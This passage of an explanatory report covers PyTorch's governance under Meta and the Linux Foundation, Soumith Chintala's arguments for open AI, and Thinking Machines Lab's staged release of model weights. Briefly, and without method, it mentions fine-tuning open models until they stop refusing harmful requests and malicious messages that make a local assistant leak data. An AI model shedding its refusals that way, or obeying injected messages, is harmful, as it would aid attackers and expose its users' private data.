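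Meta's employees made 88,001 commits, or 71% of the total. Other companies accounted for 18%, and everyone else for 11%. Meta's 1,942 contributors averaged about 45 commits each, those at other companies about 30, and the rest fewer than four. Meta's true share is probably higher, because some of its employees may have used private email addresses.

A commit can be a corrected typo or a new compiler feature, so these shares only roughly measure engineering effort. They also cover the project's whole history, so they can hide a recent decline. Bug reports and feature requests come from a much wider group. Meta employees wrote 53%, and more than 20,000 people without a known company affiliation wrote another 32%.

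Yue and Nagle also studied whether the 2022 transfer to the Linux Foundation changed who contributes to PyTorch. Their theory concerns what economists call hold-up. A chip maker that adapts its software to PyTorch makes an investment worth little elsewhere, and whoever controls PyTorch could later drop support for its chips. A company that only uses PyTorch runs less risk, since the license lets it keep using the code whatever happens. Ending Meta's sole control should therefore encourage contributions from chip makers more than from users.

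One study compared contributions before and after the transfer, using data from April 2020 to September 2023. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. The whole increase came from chip makers, with no change among application developers and cloud providers. Meta's own participation rose and then dropped, so the total number of contributors grew only a little.

The theory predicts that pattern, but other events could have contributed to it. ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer and set off a rush for AI chips, which gave every chip maker a new reason to support PyTorch. Meta also laid off about 11,000 people that November, which could explain some of its decline. The researchers used contributors to Google's TensorFlow as a comparison group, which helps account for trends that affected both frameworks. But TensorFlow was already on a different path before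 the transfer, so they didn't rely on it for their simpler comparisons. Nagle's lab receives funding from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study.

The foundation's charter keeps its board out of technical decisions, and the core maintainers, most of them at Meta, kept the final say. This weakens Yue and Nagle's suggestion that the board could step in if Meta wanted to drop support for a rival's chips. If the transfer did reassure chip makers, it was probably because Meta would have found it more embarrassing to act against fellow members, or because the maintainers had put their rules in writing.

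It's harder to tell whether Meta's engineering team has shrunk since Chintala left. The maintainer lists show no wave of departures around the vote. Between April and June 2026, Kapil Sharma joined the maintainers of the distributed training module, and Ke Wen returned from emeritus status. But the lists record who is active in the project, not who works at Meta, and they don't show whether the October 2025 job cuts affected the PyTorch team.

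### Whether Meta still controls the last step

Yue and Nagle wrote that, as of July 2024, only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change, as PyTorch's older rules said. They also described the public code as technically a copy of Meta's internal version. They cited the project's FAQ and a 2021 blog post.

Those answers were probably out of date. *Governance process been actualized*, a PyTorch rule change that Chintala approved, made the `merge_rules` file the authoritative list of maintainers because that file "actually defines permissions". Under the May 2026 instructions for the build and testing module, new maintainers still add themselves to the file through a public proposal. Permission to approve code therefore seems to depend on a file that anyone can inspect, and maintainers outside Meta can probably get a change added without a Meta employee's help.

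Meta may still have more practical influence over the result than other companies do. It has long run its products on the newest version of the code rather than waiting for a release, so its engineers are likely to notice quickly when a change breaks something and to press for that change to be removed.

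## Chintala's public case for open AI

Chintala believes that AI models and the tools for building them should be open. He argued this at greatest length in a March 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust* (2024). He returned to the subject in a conference talk that July, in another talk on personal assistants, and in his farewell post of November 2025. Meta employed him throughout, and at the time of the interview it was giving away the weights of its Llama language models. His views therefore suited his employer, but he said he would push for open source whatever his job was.

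He traced this to growing up in India, where he had almost no internet access even in college. As knowledge spread beyond a few centers, he learned faster and for free.

### Open code, open weights and fully open models

In the interview Chintala preferred "open" to "open source", because nobody knows what "source" means for a model's weights. PyTorch's source code contains what a programmer needs to understand, change and rebuild the library. A language model's weights are the product of a training run. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, but the weights don't include the data or code that produced them. A fully open model also comes with that data and code, so outsiders with enough computing power could repeat the training.

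Meta was partly open about its language model OPT-175B in 2022, when it published the logbook of the training run. Chintala was proud of that release because nobody had explained in detail before why such training is so hard.

Chintala's concern for science supports this fuller kind of openness. In *Unapologetically Open Science*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chintala (2024) called the field's turn toward closed work "alarming for scientific progress". In the interview he warned that scientists who work in isolation end up believing their own claims. Open weights let other scientists test a finished model, but they also need the methods and the data to check how it was made.

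### Trust and power

Chintala's argument about trust mostly concerns power, rather than the common point that users can inspect open software. He finds closed AI hard to trust because it puts decisions in the hands of two or three companies. He also described Silicon Valley as a cultural bubble, where his friends talk about Dyson spheres (imagined structures that enclose a star) while most of the world neither knows nor cares about them. If AI is to reflect human values, he said, everyone should have access to it and be able to give feedback.

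Open weights support this argument because a provider can change, restrict or shut down a closed model, but can't do that to a copy of an open one on someone else's computer. But someone still has to develop the next model, and Chintala acknowledged that a band of volunteers can't feasibly do what a large company does when it pays for such work and gives away the result. Llama's users, for example, depended on Meta for a better version, though they could keep the one they had.

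The ability to inspect what is released is a weaker argument for releasing model weights than for releasing code. A programmer who gets a wrong result from PyTorch can look for the responsible line. Someone with a model's weights can test its behavior and study its internal workings, but can't read its training data from them. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the training data for its Inkling model as including public internet content, public data repositories and third-party datasets. A user can't tell from this description whether the data included a particular book or the answers to a test on which Inkling scored well.

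### Who can use an open model

Chintala argues for wider access with the example of a student in India who has no money. Closed models eventually cost money, so the student can't use them. The student can use a downloadable model and, as he put it, won't care about the license or even understand it. In his farewell post Chintala wrote that the barrier to entry he had wanted to lower was "almost gone", and that people now learn PyTorch in classrooms from MIT to rural India.

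That is good evidence for free tools, which run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest models need far more powerful hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion parameters as the first in its class to run on a desktop. That desktop setup is two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so Chintala's student could download the weights but not run them.

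Such a student would more likely rent the model from one of the companies that host it. In 2024, Chintala compared this business to laundromats. He expected competition to push profits to the minimum, because any trick for running models faster spreads within a month or two. The student would have to pay, but could change suppliers and keep the same model.

Access is also worth more if open models are nearly as good as closed ones. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported results on 69 tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 63 on average. The best open-weight model on the test, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 60.5, about 4% fewer than Astra and slightly more than Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

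This is a single narrow test, and open models from outside China are weaker. Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab's newest model, solved 54.25 of the same tasks. On a broader index it scored 31, level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That score made it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights.

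### The feedback that open models lack

Chintala thought open models had one serious weakness: their developers learned too little from users. OpenAI and its competitors can use their customers' ratings to improve their models. In 2024 many apps for open models had no feedback button, and developers kept reusing a few small datasets of human preferences. Without giving measurements, Chintala guessed that people used open models, taken together, about as much as GPT, but that feedback from less than 1% of this use reached the models' developers.

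Chintala proposed a central store for feedback that Hugging Face or another organization might fund. Volunteers would add a button to popular apps, and each click would send in a piece of text marked good or bad. Researchers would filter out spam and hidden advertising. He thought this could let open models overtake OpenAI, though probably not Google, which reaches people through Android, Chrome and Gmail.

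One of the interviewers mentioned Open Assistant, a project that had collected feedback on its own website and had recently ended. Critics said that people who visit a site to rate answers aren't typical users. Chintala's plan would partly avoid this problem by collecting ratings inside the apps people already use, but perhaps a hundred of those apps would have to take part.

PyTorch never had this difficulty to the same degree, because once its maintainers accept a bug fix, every user gets it with the next release. Someone who trains an open model further ends up with a separate set of weights, and there is no equally simple way to combine thousands of these into one better model. PyTorch's history is therefore a poor guide to how quickly open models will improve.

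### Whether openness is good business

Chintala credited Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former chief technology officer, with believing that open-sourcing is "a sound business strategy". He had explained in the 2024 interview that when Facebook set up its AI lab, FAIR, the state of AI limited what the company could do in its products, for example in moderating posts, so any advance helped, whether or not Facebook owned it. Meta pays for PyTorch for a similar reason. It sells neither chips nor cloud computing, and having its own framework as the industry standard gives it a head start and some leverage.

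The argument is convincing for PyTorch, because other companies contribute code and help pay for the tests, but less so for a powerful language model, which is expensive to train and which a company can sell directly. Chintala said the case for releasing Llama was "a bit more nuanced".

On October 12, 2026, Meta introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them through an API, a paid or otherwise controlled connection to its own servers. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Wang still expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its center to be in the United States.

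*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the company's change of direction. One condition is Meta's own license, which has what the company calls "limited commercial terms", though many developers can use the model for free. PyTorch's license has no such limits. Meta evidently still sees a commercial benefit in openness, but for models a step below its best, which is a narrower strategy than the one Chintala praised when he left.

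The same release also depended on open code. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), developers can train the model further with TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool, and run it faster with routines written in Helion, one of the foundation's projects. Those tools would be open even if Meta had not released the weights.

### Private assistants

Chintala has also argued, in a talk, that a personal AI assistant should run on its owner's computer. AI Engineer, which organized the talk, lists it under 2025, but Chintala's own list of appearances dates it to June 2024. In the organizer's summary, an agent is a system that can act as well as look things up. To be reliable, it needs information from the user's messages, email, calendar and bank. An assistant that sees the calendar but not the email canceling a meeting could send its owner to the meeting anyway.

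Few people would want to hand all of this to one company. Chintala suggested using an always-on Mac mini at home, which avoids the short battery life of wearables and the restrictions of phone operating systems. He also wanted assistants to distinguish small mistakes from serious ones, such as an expensive purchase, and to ask for approval before risking a serious one.

This argument supports open weights most directly, because the user needs a model to download. It doesn't require releasing the training data, and a company could in principle license a closed model for home use. A local model doesn't guarantee privacy either. An assistant that sends email and makes purchases has to share some information, and a malicious message could cause it to share more. The approval step is useful no matter who runs the model.

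Private assistants are also hard to reconcile with Chintala's plan for shared feedback, because the conversations developers could learn most from are the ones users have most reason to keep private. In the interview, he discussed the danger of spam in the central store, but not privacy. An opt-in system might serve both aims, but with less feedback.

### The risks of releasing weights

The most serious objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. If a company discovers that people are using its closed model to break into computers, it can block them or withdraw the model, but copies of public weights stay in circulation. Users can also train an open model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer can't see them doing it.

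Chintala replied in the interview that he thought people who grew up in a society they trusted tend to consider closed models safer, while those who grew up with a corrupt government tend to prefer open ones. He placed himself firmly in the second group and predicted that openness would lead to better outcomes for society. He took no position there on whether governments should regulate open models.

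He may be right about where these opinions come from, but that doesn't show which of them is correct. A person can distrust both governments and large companies and still worry about what a criminal would do with a capable model. The concentrated power he points to is a real drawback of keeping models closed, and it should be weighed against the risk of misuse, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

PyTorch's success can't settle the question either. PyTorch gives an attacker little without the data, chips and skill to train a dangerous model, whereas released weights already contain the trained ability. PyTorch's users also have good reason to install a new version that fixes a flaw, while someone who wants a dangerous model has good reason to keep the old weights.

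Thinking Machines Lab has given a more direct answer than Chintala did. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, accepts that release is irreversible and calls indiscriminate release unsafe. It mentions Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Such a model could help defenders repair flaws or help attackers exploit them first. The company says it is uncertain which effect would be larger.

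Its solution is to release models in stages. A company might first offer a model only through its own monitored servers, or only to defenders it has vetted, and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, had four outside organizations look for dangerous behavior, and trained the model further to see how harmful it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models.

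The company took the removal of safeguards seriously enough to test for it. But its comparison with existing open models has a weakness, because if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The company calls a favorable comparison "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

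### What Thinking Machines Lab has opened

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* set out the company's general philosophy in July 2026. It is a company statement, not Chintala's, but it resembles what he said in 2024. It mainly argues that knowledge and values are spread among many people, so a few laboratories shouldn't decide how all AI behaves. A shopkeeper, for example, knows things about the shop that no central database contains. The company wants organizations to own models and train their own values into the weights, because it thinks instructions in a prompt change only a model's surface behavior.

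Thinking Machines Lab also has a commercial interest here, since it sells Tinker, a service for customizing models. In the statement, the company commits to building strong models, customization tools and better interfaces, and to publishing research, but not to releasing the weights of every model.

In practice its record has been more open than Meta's, as the main releases of 2026 show:

| Model | Company | Launch | Weights at launch | License for the weights |
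|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 15 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Glimmer | Meta | August | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | October 12 | Closed | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 15 | Open | Meta's own, with commercial limits |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | November 5 | Closed | Apache 2.0, planned for the following week |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that permits commercial use. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Thinking Machines Lab, because the company had less to lose. It said at the launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presented it as a good starting point for customization. A company that earns money from customizing models has a reason to give them away, much as Meta had with PyTorch.

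Inkling also benefited from other companies' open models. Its last phase of training used data generated by such models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In 2024 Chintala said that copying GPT-4's behavior into another model and calling the result "synthetic data" felt disingenuous, and that society had not settled how much one model may take from another.

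Inkling 2 Small was the first test of staged release. The company kept the weights closed while outside testers finished their work, and planned to publish them a week later. A week may be enough to complete tests, but it gives defenders little time to learn from the model and repair their systems. Customers could train their own versions on Tinker but couldn't download them until the company released the weights. In the meantime they were renting their customized models, which the July statement warns against.
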